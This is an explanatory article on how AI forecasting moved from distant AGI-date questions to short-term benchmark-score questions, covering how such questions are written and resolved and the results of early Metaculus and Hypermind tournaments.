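# The move from distant AGI dates to short-term benchmark questions in AI forecasting

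## Forecasting questions about AI: distant dates and near test scores

AI forecasting is the practice of making checkable predictions about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and by when. Researchers have made guesses about this since the field began, mostly in essays and interviews where nobody scored them. On online platforms and in tournaments, forecasters state probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and earn points based on what happens.

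For a long time, the question that drew the most interest was when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, would arrive. From about 2020, forecasting groups began to ask many more narrow questions, such as what percentage of the problems in a certain mathematics test the best AI system would solve by the following June.

A *forecasting question* is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. "Will any AI system score at least 90% on the MATH test by 30 June 2027?" nearly qualifies, but it still needs rules for whose reports count and which aids the system may use. "Will AI be good at mathematics by 2027?" is too vague, because two honest people could look at the same system in 2027 and disagree. When the question is due, someone applies the rules and announces the answer, a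 decision forecasters call the *resolution*. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and its resolution, so a forecast made in January on a question that resolves in June has a horizon of five months.

MATH is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks are convenient for people who write forecasting questions because their makers have already decided what the tasks are and what counts as a right answer.

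### A score by a date, or a date for a score

The problems in the MATH dataset come from mathematics contests, and a system has to write out its answers instead of picking them from a list. In July 2022 Metaculus, an online platform that collects and pools its users' forecasts, opened the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). Forecasters had to predict the highest accuracy that anyone would have credibly claimed for a machine-learning system by 30 June of a given year. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose group released MATH, explains in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the rules included a ban on training with the test problems.

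The answer for June 2023 was 69.6%. The pooled forecast of Metaculus users was slightly too high, with a median of 76.3% and the middle half of its probability between 70.71% and 79.53%. Its baseline score over the life of the question was 7.1, where a forecast that spread its probability evenly over every possible result would have scored zero.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and is due to close on 24 December 2199. Forecasters spread probability over dates. The median of the pooled forecast is the date by which the crowd thinks such a system is as likely as not to have appeared.

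Both kinds of question can be stated in terms of *S*(*t*), the best published score on some benchmark at date *t*. The MATH question fixes *t* and asks for *S*(*t*). A date question fixes a score *c* and asks for the first *t* at which *S*(*t*) ≥ *c*. Date questions can also be short-term, as "When will a system first reach 80% on MATH?" would have been. The AGI question was distant because its author required so much of a system to reach *c*.

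### What counts as general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the date of AGI. The older one opened in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and Metaculus now lists it as a question about the first "weakly general" AI system. Its original text describes AGI as "rather difficult to precisely define" and aims for a definition more closely tied to established benchmarks. The newer question, from August 2020, has stricter criteria. The prediction-market site Manifold mirrors it under the same title, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and reproduces the criteria at length.

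| | First weakly general AI system | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | At least 75% in every subject of MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics and code | 75th percentile of human students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, with one attempt at each |
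| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense, and the SAT is an American college entrance exam. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level, and APPS is a collection of programming problems. The minimum score of 75% in every MMLU subject comes from the older wording that Manifold copied. Metaculus has also edited the weak question, removing its original limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.

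Both questions require a single "unified" system to meet all four conditions. It should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress while it builds the car. This excludes a bundle of four specialised programs that share an interface.

A public demonstration can resolve either question, and so can a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system would pass. If there is a dispute over the weak question, its author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. On the newer question, a vote by such a committee is a separate, third way to resolve it.

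AGI-date questions have included tests from the beginning, and MMLU and APPS are benchmarks in the same sense as MATH. These questions differ from score questions in their longer horizon and in the number of tests that one system must pass. A single system can't meet all four conditions before each has been met by at least one system. Suppose a forecaster gives each condition a 90% chance of being met by the end of 2030. The chance that a single system has met all four by then is at most 90%. If the four were independent, it would be about 66% (0.9 to the fourth power), before allowing for the requirement that the same system meet them all. MMLU scores are now close to the ceiling, but this has done little to settle the question, because the date depends on the last condition to be met. A good forecast therefore probably depends more on the conditions involving toy cars and hostile judges.

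In a copy of the Metaculus question list from 26 October 2026, the median forecast is 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the first general system, from about 1,900. Both forecasts have a wide spread. For the general system, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036, and another quarter falls after that.

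The medians also shift over time. In August 2025, the median for the weak question was 19 April 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). By mid-2026 the Metaculus median had moved fourteen months later, to 23 June 2028, but by October it had moved most of the way back. The median for the general question moved from July 2032 to November 2030 between August 2025 and October 2026.

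"Distant" no longer describes the weak question very well. Its median is now about ten months away, whereas the MATH question's last deadline was almost three years away when the question opened in 2022.

### The case against distant questions

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the fullest account of the problems with distant questions. Nuño Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, and his first concern is the lack of feedback. People improve at forecasting by predicting, checking and adjusting, and a question that takes fifteen years to resolve allows hardly any such rounds. Someone who forecast on the general-AI question in August 2020 has waited more than six years for a score, while a forecaster on the MATH question had a first result within about a year.

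Without scores, a bad habit can also pass for a good one. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other great catastrophe. On average, one takes fifty years to arrive. Until then, a forecaster who says "about 0%" every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. But this example is also an argument against practicing on short questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a fine rule for the next six months and could be a terrible one for the next twenty years, and a forecaster who learned it from many questions that resolved quickly may not know where it came from.

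Distant questions may also not be worth asking if nobody can forecast that far ahead. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularized the word "superforecaster", on his early research, in which experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. He contrasts this with *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which experts looking 25 years ahead reached a Brier score of 0.07. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so a perfect score is zero.) That score is respectable, but predicting no change tends to work well for slow-moving variables, and it would be rash to assume that AI is one of them.

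Some questions resolve too late for the answer to be useful. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will permanently disempower humanity won't be able to collect any winnings. Sempere points out that good news also distorts the incentives, because a prize is worth little in a world of unimaginable wealth, so forecasters gain more by predicting that the wealth won't come. This objection is strong against questions about extinction or utopia but much weaker against the two Metaculus questions, since the world could easily go on as before after a machine assembles a model Ferrari.

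Definitions are a more everyday problem. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise enough to forecast. If a question writer leaves the term loose, forecasters will answer slightly different questions, but defining it precisely can take a great deal of effort. Sempere mentions a compromise from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, which is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. He thinks this helps but means more work and some boredom for the forecasters.

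Even a detailed definition leaves room for argument. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports a 2025 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with another person and with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and then took the machine for the human 73% of the time. This clearly doesn't meet the Turing test requirement in Metaculus's general-AI question, which calls for a two-hour test with judges instructed to identify the machine. Whether it meets the requirement in the weak question depends on what a Loebner silver medal would have taken, which is harder to establish than the length of a conversation.

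A headline such as "forecasters expect AGI in 2030" suggests to readers a machine that could do anybody's job. The criteria don't require holding a job, running a laboratory or earning money, so a system could meet all of them and still be a poor substitute for most workers. AI might also transform office work and scientific research while the question stayed open because robots still had trouble handling small plastic parts. The forecasters themselves may not all keep to the criteria. If some of them answer the headline and others the criteria, the median combines two different forecasts in proportions that outsiders can't determine.

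Short-term questions can be scored sooner, but some of these complaints still apply to them. Sempere finds that even computing operations per dollar is hard to define, because people disagree about which numerical precision to assume and about what a dollar means when a chip maker invests in a company that then buys its chips. He also complains that AI forecasts are seldom relevant to any particular decision. His examples, from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, include a question about how many preprints on language processing would appear over nine years. Resolution can also be late. Metaculus had planned to resolve the last part of the MATH question on 29 August 2025, but it was still unresolved that October.

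### Two claims about the change

There are early reasons to be wary of two claims about the move toward benchmark questions. The first is that the groups employing forecasters changed their practice because the forecasters had missed badly. The second is that short questions replaced long ones.

In the best-known miss, forecasters expected the top score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had already commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, asking about benchmark scores, computing power, counts of papers and economic indicators, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). The 2022 miss came too late to explain that commission, but it may explain why others followed, or why they chose the questions they did.

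The AGI-date questions are still open and still gaining forecasters. The general-AI question had 1,741 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,900 in October 2026. In the October list, Metaculus shows it alongside a short-term question, with 755 forecasters, about the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, before 2027. The comparison favors the older question because it has had six years to attract forecasters. The counts also don't show how many forecasters have reviewed their predictions recently.

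## How a benchmark question is written and resolved

The writer of a benchmark question has to specify the benchmark version, the metric, which systems are eligible, what tools and training data they may use, how many attempts they get, whose report counts, the deadline, and how the question resolves if no report appears. Gaps in these rules usually cause trouble later, when a company announces a score that some forecasters think should count and others don't, and everyone can already see who would gain from each interpretation.

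### The RE-Bench question

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and forecasting surveys about AI, wrote one of the more complete sets of resolution criteria. In a survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, it asked what the best score by any AI system on RE-Bench would be by the end of 2025. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, built RE-Bench from seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as fine-tuning a language model or making a program for a graphics chip run faster. The problems are measured differently, so METR sets the starting code at 0 and an expert's solution at 1 on each, then averages the results. Scores can exceed 1, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) puts the most that a person could reach in a week at about 1.5 to 1.8.

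A market on the same question, Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, has the rules at length.

| Choice | Rule in the RE-Bench question |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | The original seven tasks |
| Number | The best normalised score; a value exactly on the boundary between two answer ranges goes to the higher range |
| Eligible systems | Any AI system that works within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over METR's human experts |
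| Tools | Allowed, but no internet access if the humans had none |
| Cost | No more computing than the wages of a person who does the task equally well would buy |
| Training data | The resolver adjusts or disqualifies a score if there is evidence that contamination raised it substantially |
| Attempts | Several, keeping the best |
| Whose report | AI Digest's |
| Deadline | 31 December 2025 |
| No report | No rule |

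*Contamination* is the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data.

Most of these rules, including the one on attempts, are meant to ensure a fair comparison between the AI system and a skilled person doing the same work. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record with a score of 0.61. It made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task, and an automatic grader picked the best (written as PASS@128). The score counted because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked, and because the costs were similar. The attempts cost about $1,300, against about $1,500 for a median expert, who spent eight hours and reached 0.66.

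SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repair jobs from real software projects. OpenAI had reported a score of 71.7% for its o3 model, using the best of five attempts. Binksmith and colleagues rejected that score because working programmers can't usually check a repair against the hidden tests that determine whether it is right.

Allowing more attempts at each problem can greatly raise a model's score. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 30% chance on one attempt becomes 83% on five. If the question doesn't fix the number of attempts, two honest people can defend answers many points apart.

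The score that the resolver would not have accepted still influenced the forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later reviewed the survey with its organisers. Their review, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, lists 71.7% as the SWE-bench record after o3's announcement, and some of the forecasters who expected fast progress had extrapolated from about 72%.

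### The test and the number

Benchmark makers correct, extend and replace their tests, so a forecasting question has to specify which version it uses. Binksmith and colleagues knew that the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench might change, so they tied their question to the set in the original paper of August 2024. Otherwise, forecasters would have had to predict which exercises would be added as well as how well AI would do on them.

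Tying a question to one version of a benchmark creates a different risk, that nobody will run all of the old test. The RE-Bench question was about seven tasks, but the score that settled it, 1.13 from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of them, according to Epoch AI. Under a strict reading of the question, that score would not have counted.

AI Digest wrote looser clauses for its 2026 survey. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The resolver will use whatever scores Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, even if the method has changed. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* is about the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that models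 can complete at a stated success rate. A new set of METR tasks can be used if it is clearly a successor to the old one and about as difficult. Clauses like these allow a question to be resolved after its benchmark changes, but forecasters must also predict the resolver's judgment.

One benchmark can also produce several numbers. OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, has four leaderboards for different forms of input, such as screenshots or a text description of the screen. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) leaves much less room for argument. It specifies the "Rank (UB)" column of the text leaderboard on LMArena, a crowdsourced ranking of language models, as read at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 12 December 2025.

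When forecasters choose among ranges of scores, the ranges can go out of date. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* concerns a collection of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. The highest range was 30% to 100%, and in one copy of the market traders gave it a probability of 89%. Final scores of 35% and 95% would both fall in that range, so the market's prices gave little indication of which was more likely. Manifold directed people to a duplicate market with better ranges.

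### Systems and tools

Some benchmarks have more than one competition. One forecaster admitted misreading the terms of a question about the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Entries for the benchmark's prize must run without internet services and with about $50 of computing per submission, and entrants must publish their code. Those rules exclude commercial models such as xAI's Grok 4, which are ranked on a separate public leaderboard. "The best score on ARC-AGI-2" could refer to either competition, and a forecaster who follows news of the big commercial models will probably assume it means the public leaderboard.

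Question writers also forget to specify which tools a model may use. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, a market on a very difficult test of academic knowledge, a trader asked whether models that search the web were eligible. Another thought that an AI system is still an AI system whatever tools it uses. A third then asked about a live chat with human experts, and everyone agreed that this went too far, but they had no rule that allowed web search and excluded human experts.

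The cost limit in the RE-Bench question addresses a related problem, which is that a developer with enough money can buy a higher score by running a model for longer. The limit is hard to apply when the developer doesn't publish what the run cost. AI Digest set a similar limit for FrontierMath, and OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was still open. Binksmith and colleagues had to estimate the costs of o3 and of human mathematicians and then interpolate to reach 24%, which they marked as unconfirmed.

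### What counted on MATH

Steinhardt's question about the MATH dataset, which resolved at 69.6% for June 2023, restricted training data from the start. The accepted score came from researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Their paper also described a way of choosing among many attempted solutions that raised accuracy by about ten points over a majority vote. That result didn't count because the researchers had trained the system on data that the rules excluded.

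Because of the exclusion, the Metaculus crowd's forecast turned out slightly too optimistic instead of slightly too cautious. The accepted score fell just below the range in which the crowd had put the middle half of its probability. With the excluded result, the answer would have been around 80%, at the upper end of that range.

There was a longer argument about whether models could use tools. An August 2023 paper reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. The result came too late for the June 2023 answer, but the question also covered 2024 and 2025. A reader of Steinhardt's review asked whether such results were really ineligible, since nothing in the Metaculus text seemed to exclude them. One of the dataset's designers replied that a comment from early 2022 had already ruled out calculators and scripts.

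That comment appeared under a different question, Barnett's (2021) *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which asked for the best result by 2025. This question opened in December 2021, so even there the restriction came after forecasting had begun. The designer conceded that the text of Steinhardt's question might not include the restriction.

The restriction makes sense because many of the problems come from contests that forbid calculators, and the designers had compared the models with people who worked without them. In some of those contests, a short program can try a thousand answers and find the one that works, so a high score would mainly show that the model can write short programs. The designers didn't object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them.

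The reader was still unconvinced, because a language model already runs on a computer and its network could in principle contain something that works as a calculator, so banning an external one seemed odd. The designer answered that exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic, and that the difference between a model with tools and one without is clear enough in practice.

The designer has the better argument about what MATH is meant to test. But that argument doesn't settle what the forecasters on Steinhardt's question had agreed to predict, and nobody should have to read the comments under another question to find out. The disputed score mattered less once Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%, more than ten points above it.

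### Reports and deadlines

Steinhardt's question about MMLU has fuller rules on whose report counts. According to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a developer need not release the model, but its score must appear in a published paper or through an industry lab's official channel, such as a research blog or press release. In doubtful cases, the resolver defers to a named leaderboard. Without such a rule, forecasters could argue over whether an employee's claim on social media is credible.

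A developer's score and an independent one may differ because the testers used different *harnesses*, the software, tools and settings used to run a model on a benchmark. Bayesian, a user who writes AI questions on Manifold, encountered this problem in November 2025 while trying to determine which AI system was the best. Epoch AI's evaluation used a weaker harness than the one behind the highest reported score, and the question didn't specify which result to use. Bayesian proposed letting someone uninvolved guess which model was really ahead.

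For the FrontierMath question in AI Digest's survey, forecasters saw a score of about 25% for o3 from OpenAI's internal tests, but the year-end answer came from Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI notes that o3's best score in its own tests was about 18.7%, so anyone who extrapolated from OpenAI's figure started about six points too high.

A deadline can be vague even when it has a date, because a model may come out in December and get its first independent test in February. Metaculus' copy of the RE-Bench question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2024), closed on 31 December 2025 and was due to resolve the next day. That left almost no time for late tests, or for the resolver to find everything already public. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI first gave the year-end OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%.

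A question about the best published score can be resolved even if no new report appears, because the old record stands. But an unchanged record can mean either that AI has stopped improving on the benchmark or that laboratories have stopped using it.

The default doesn't help if the source changes. The resolver may then have to *annul* the question, closing it without an answer or a score because its criteria cannot be applied. AI Digest had also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system, and Binksmith and colleagues announced that the questions on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would resolve as ambiguous. The persuasion question did, but the other eventually resolved "yes". Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, seems to have met the criteria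 as originally worded. That may well be the right answer, but a forecaster who had read the announcement in May would have stopped thinking about the question.

Other questions close and remain unresolved for a time, as the last part of the MATH question did. The similar question about MMLU, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025 and was due to be resolved the next day. Metaculus then listed it as awaiting resolution.

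### Capability and publication

Even with perfect criteria, a benchmark question asks about two things at once: what AI systems can do and what people have published about them. Suppose that *s*ᵢ is the score in eligible result *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the date on which someone published it. The best published score at date *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = max { *s*ᵢ : *r*ᵢ ≤ *t* }.

The formula excludes untested systems and scores that a company doesn't publish. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance that an eligible system will be good enough for *S*(*t*) to reach some level by the deadline, and multiply it by the chance that, if so, someone will test the system and publish the score in time. If these are 90% and 80%, the answer is 72%.

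The date of publication mattered most for MATH in 2022. Google's Minerva, which scored the 50.3% that surprised forecasters, came out on 30 June, the day of the deadline. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had released Minerva a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been a mild overestimate instead of the best-known example of forecasters underestimating AI, even though the model would have been just as good at mathematics. The timing doesn't excuse the forecasters, who had given very little probability to a score near 50%, but it's a reason not to conclude much from a single deadline.

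Reported scores can also lag behind what models can do because no one publishes a better result. GPT-4 held the MMLU record in June 2023 with a simple prompt that showed it five worked examples before each question. People already knew of better prompting methods that would probably have raised the score, but no one had formally documented the gain on MMLU, so it couldn't affect how the question resolved. The RE-Bench result may be low for a similar reason. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had evaluated them in time.

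Forecasters try to allow for secrecy, but they can overestimate it. Many of AI Digest's respondents expected laboratories to withhold high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this one of the two likely reasons the respondents' forecasts were too low. Question writers can also miss a published score. The survey told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues say they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

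### Forecasters who already know the answer

Some people can learn a model's benchmark score before it is announced, including the laboratory's employees and the outside partners who test models before release. One such person took part in two forecasting contests in 2022: the XPT, a tournament for AI experts and generalist forecasters, and a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts. This forecaster skipped the MMLU question and some others after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

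Another reader of Steinhardt's review thought this was a waste. The reader argued that prediction markets exist to produce accurate probabilities, so insiders should be allowed to bet because what they know makes the probabilities more accurate. The forecaster strongly disagreed, because employees and testing partners have promised to keep the company's secrets, and betting on those secrets breaks that promise just as leaking them would. In the forecaster's view, this wrongs the company that trusted them, even if the market benefits.

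Both could be right, since a bet can improve the price and still break a contract. But the case for allowing insiders is weaker for benchmark questions than for most. Steinhardt wanted to find out how well people can foresee progress in AI. An insider who submits a result they already know doesn't help answer that, and makes the crowd look better at forecasting than it is. Insiders may also influence when a score is released, which people with money on the answer shouldn't do. With Minerva, a single day made a difference of about 43 points.

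Recusal also has a drawback, because the pooled forecast loses its best-informed member without the other forecasters knowing. A question writer could at least require insiders to identify themselves. The criteria for the RE-Bench and MMLU questions include detailed rules about which systems are eligible, but no rules about who may forecast.

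## The first benchmark tournaments, 2019 to 2022

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for two early contests in which many people forecast benchmark scores. Metaculus ran the first, which also included questions about chips, research papers and share prices. Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up the second on Hypermind and asked mainly about benchmarks. Forecasters in both contests tended to underestimate how fast scores would rise.

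### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. It recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, which would collaborate with Metaculus. The tournament, called Forecasting AI Progress, did not open until 9 December 2020. People answered the questions on both platforms, but Prieto's 2023 analysis, the main account of the results, used only the Metaculus forecasts.

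He counted 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Besides the benchmark questions, some were about computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chip, and others were about how many papers on a branch of machine learning would appear online by a certain date. The economic questions covered measures such as the market value of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500, an index of American shares.

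The prizes came to $50,000, and the top five entrants shared each one, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*.

| Prize | What it rewarded | Forecasting period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 30 short-term questions | December 2020 to February 2021 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | About 30 medium-term questions | January to March 2021 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | About 30 long-term questions | February to April 2021 | $7,500 |
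| Bayes | The best results over all three rounds | December 2020 to April 2021 | $20,000 |
| Dreyfus | Essays on the long-term future of AI | | $6,500 |

The ranking for the Bayes Prize covers only 81 questions, according to Metaculus' *Hill Climbing Round*. Prieto's figure may be higher because some questions asked for values on several dates.

### Why short questions earned the prizes

Only questions with horizons up to about mid-February 2022 counted toward the prizes, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress Discussion*. Metaculus planned to pay the winners by 2022 and couldn't wait for later questions to resolve. The launch announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, had mentioned prizes for forecasts up to two years ahead, so the final rule was stricter than the announcement had suggested.

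Metaculus told entrants that the questions beyond the cutoff "might be the most important" for understanding the future of AI, and anyone who wanted a prize had to answer those as well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) explains that Metaculus did this because it wanted forecasts over many horizons, so that it could measure how accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens. Only the short questions could be scored within about a year. This also made them suit the tournament's other purpose, which according to the launch announcement was to provide a "proof of concept" for probabilistic forecasts of AI, since a funder would have little use for one that took until 2030.

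The rules gave entrants little reason to work on the distant questions, though. In one that Sempere quotes, entrants had to forecast what percentage of American GDP would come from software and information services in the last quarter of 2030. They couldn't win anything by being right, so someone there for the money could enter a quick guess and go back to the questions that paid. Metaculus did promise to keep tracking everyone's performance on the distant questions.

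Sempere suggests questions closer to real decisions, such as whether a particular line of AI safety research will succeed or whether funders will renew their support for a safety organisation. He admits that these might make worse forecasting questions. Benchmark questions can at least be settled with a number that someone is likely to publish anyway.

### Results by category

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. For each one, Prieto took the pooled forecast at the moment the question closed and worked out how much probability it had placed below the true answer. If a crowd is well calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them are above 0.5, progress has outrun the forecasts. (He reversed the scale for measures such as perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better.)

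Prieto found no overall bias across the resolved questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Its forecasts for economic indicators were also slightly too high, though this could easily be chance.

The difference between benchmarks and each of the other categories was statistically significant in a regression, with every p-value below 0.01. In a second test, the confidence intervals for benchmarks and economics overlapped by about two percentage points, so the evidence for a difference between those two is weaker. Both tests treat the questions as independent, but a single new language model can raise the record on several benchmarks at once, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the p-values suggest.

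Prieto sees problems with reading the results as a sign that AI was getting better at tests faster than people expected while the rest of the world was slow to notice. Some of the computing questions used the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the top ones don't have graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after them, so they are poor evidence about how the world has responded to AI since.

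The biggest misses were on questions about computing, economic indicators, and text and image benchmarks, and Prieto saw no common cause. He didn't think they were near misses, where a record-breaking paper came out the day before the deadline. When the crowd overestimated progress, it tended to do so by a lot. The true answer was below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than it was between the 10th and 50th, although with a well-calibrated crowd it would be between them four times as often as below.

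Prieto cites an earlier analysis, from July 2021, of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. It found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd expected too much progress. At that point, Metaculus users had little reason to think the crowd was too cautious about AI.

### A small lead over chance

Prieto measured accuracy with the *log score*, which for these questions is the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave to the true answer. A forecast that spreads probability evenly scores zero, as with the baseline score on the MATH question. The tournament's pooled forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions with numerical answers on Metaculus. If these are natural logarithms, the pooled forecasts in the tournament typically gave the true answer about twice the density that an even spread would have, and those on the site as a whole gave it almost nine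 times as much as an even spread.

About 70% of the forecasts from the crowd competing for prizes scored above zero. Even perfect knowledge of the odds wouldn't bring the figure to 100%. For example, the total of two fair dice is between 5 and 9 two thirds of the time. A forecaster who knows the exact odds beats an even spread over the eleven possible totals only when one of those five comes up.

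The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 is harder to excuse. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder than usual, or that people put less effort into them. But he scored each forecast as it stood when its question closed, and many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the answer was due, which is unusual on Metaculus. A forecast made the week before an answer comes out should normally beat one made a year before. The range the question writer chooses also affects the score, because an even spread across that range is easy to beat if the range includes many results that nobody expects.

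Between 25 and 100 forecasters answered each question, and the forecasts didn't score visibly better on questions with more people. Prieto thinks a crowd of 25 may already be past the point where extra members add much.

An earlier, smaller series did better. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran AI questions in a separate part of its site for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Of the 34 questions that had resolved, 23 were yes-or-no and 11 had numerical answers. The average log score on the numerical questions was 1.766. Prieto found no bias in either type of question, but he found very weak evidence that the yes-or-no forecasts were too close to 50%. Taken literally, his estimate would mean that a forecast of 70% should have been about 85%, but the confidence interval just reaches the value for no error.

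This series has too few questions to divide by category, so it can't confirm or refute the bias on benchmarks. The higher score also doesn't show that better forecasters would have improved the tournament's results, because the forecasters who earned it were answering different questions at a different time.

### Accuracy and the forecast horizon

Prieto used the resolved questions to make a first attempt at measuring what Metaculus had wanted to measure. He fitted a straight line to the log scores against the time between each question's close and its resolution. The line was flat, with a 95% confidence interval for its slope of −0.002 to 0.002, and allowing for the question's category didn't change the result.

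How narrow that interval is depends on the unit of time, which Prieto doesn't state. The unit is almost certainly days. With only 69 questions and scores that vary so much between them, an interval this tight per month would require horizons spread over more than a decade, and the tournament was two and a half years old. A slope of −0.002 per day is about −0.7 per year, so the data are compatible with a crowd that loses its whole average lead over an even spread when the horizon is a year longer, and equally compatible with one that improves by the same amount.

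The result does count against a very steep decline. If the crowd had scored 2.17, the Metaculus average, at six months and zero at two years, its score would have fallen by about 1.4 per year, twice the steepest fall within the interval. A gentler decline could have gone undetected, and early closing could still explain a good part of the gap between the tournament and the rest of the site.

Prieto compared horizons of less than a year with horizons of around two years, because the longest questions hadn't resolved, so the result doesn't tell us about horizons of five or ten years. The accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's early research might also have stayed flat over the first two years before it fell.

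The short-term and long-term questions also covered different subjects. If the long-term ones happened to involve quantities that hardly change, they would look easy for reasons unrelated to how far off their deadlines were. A better test would compare forecasts of the same quantity at several deadlines.

### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's contest opened in August 2021 and took forecasts until the end of September. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, divided among the four deadlines, with larger payouts for the later ones.

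Besides MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt's group chose a video recognition test called Something Something v2 and a robustness test based on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The robustness test measures how often a system still identifies a picture correctly after someone has altered it slightly to fool the system.

The forecasts were useful to Steinhardt before anyone could score them. The best score on MATH was 6.9% at the time, and the median forecast for 2025 was 52%. He had expected the problems to stay hard for much longer, and wrote that the forecast changed his view considerably. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond machine learning's abilities.

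The yearly deadlines let Steinhardt check whether the forecasters deserved trust. They also gave the forecasters practice, and after the first deadline he hoped that a year of it would mean fewer surprises. His conference talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) went beyond the four scores and used the contest to discuss how to predict machine learning in general.

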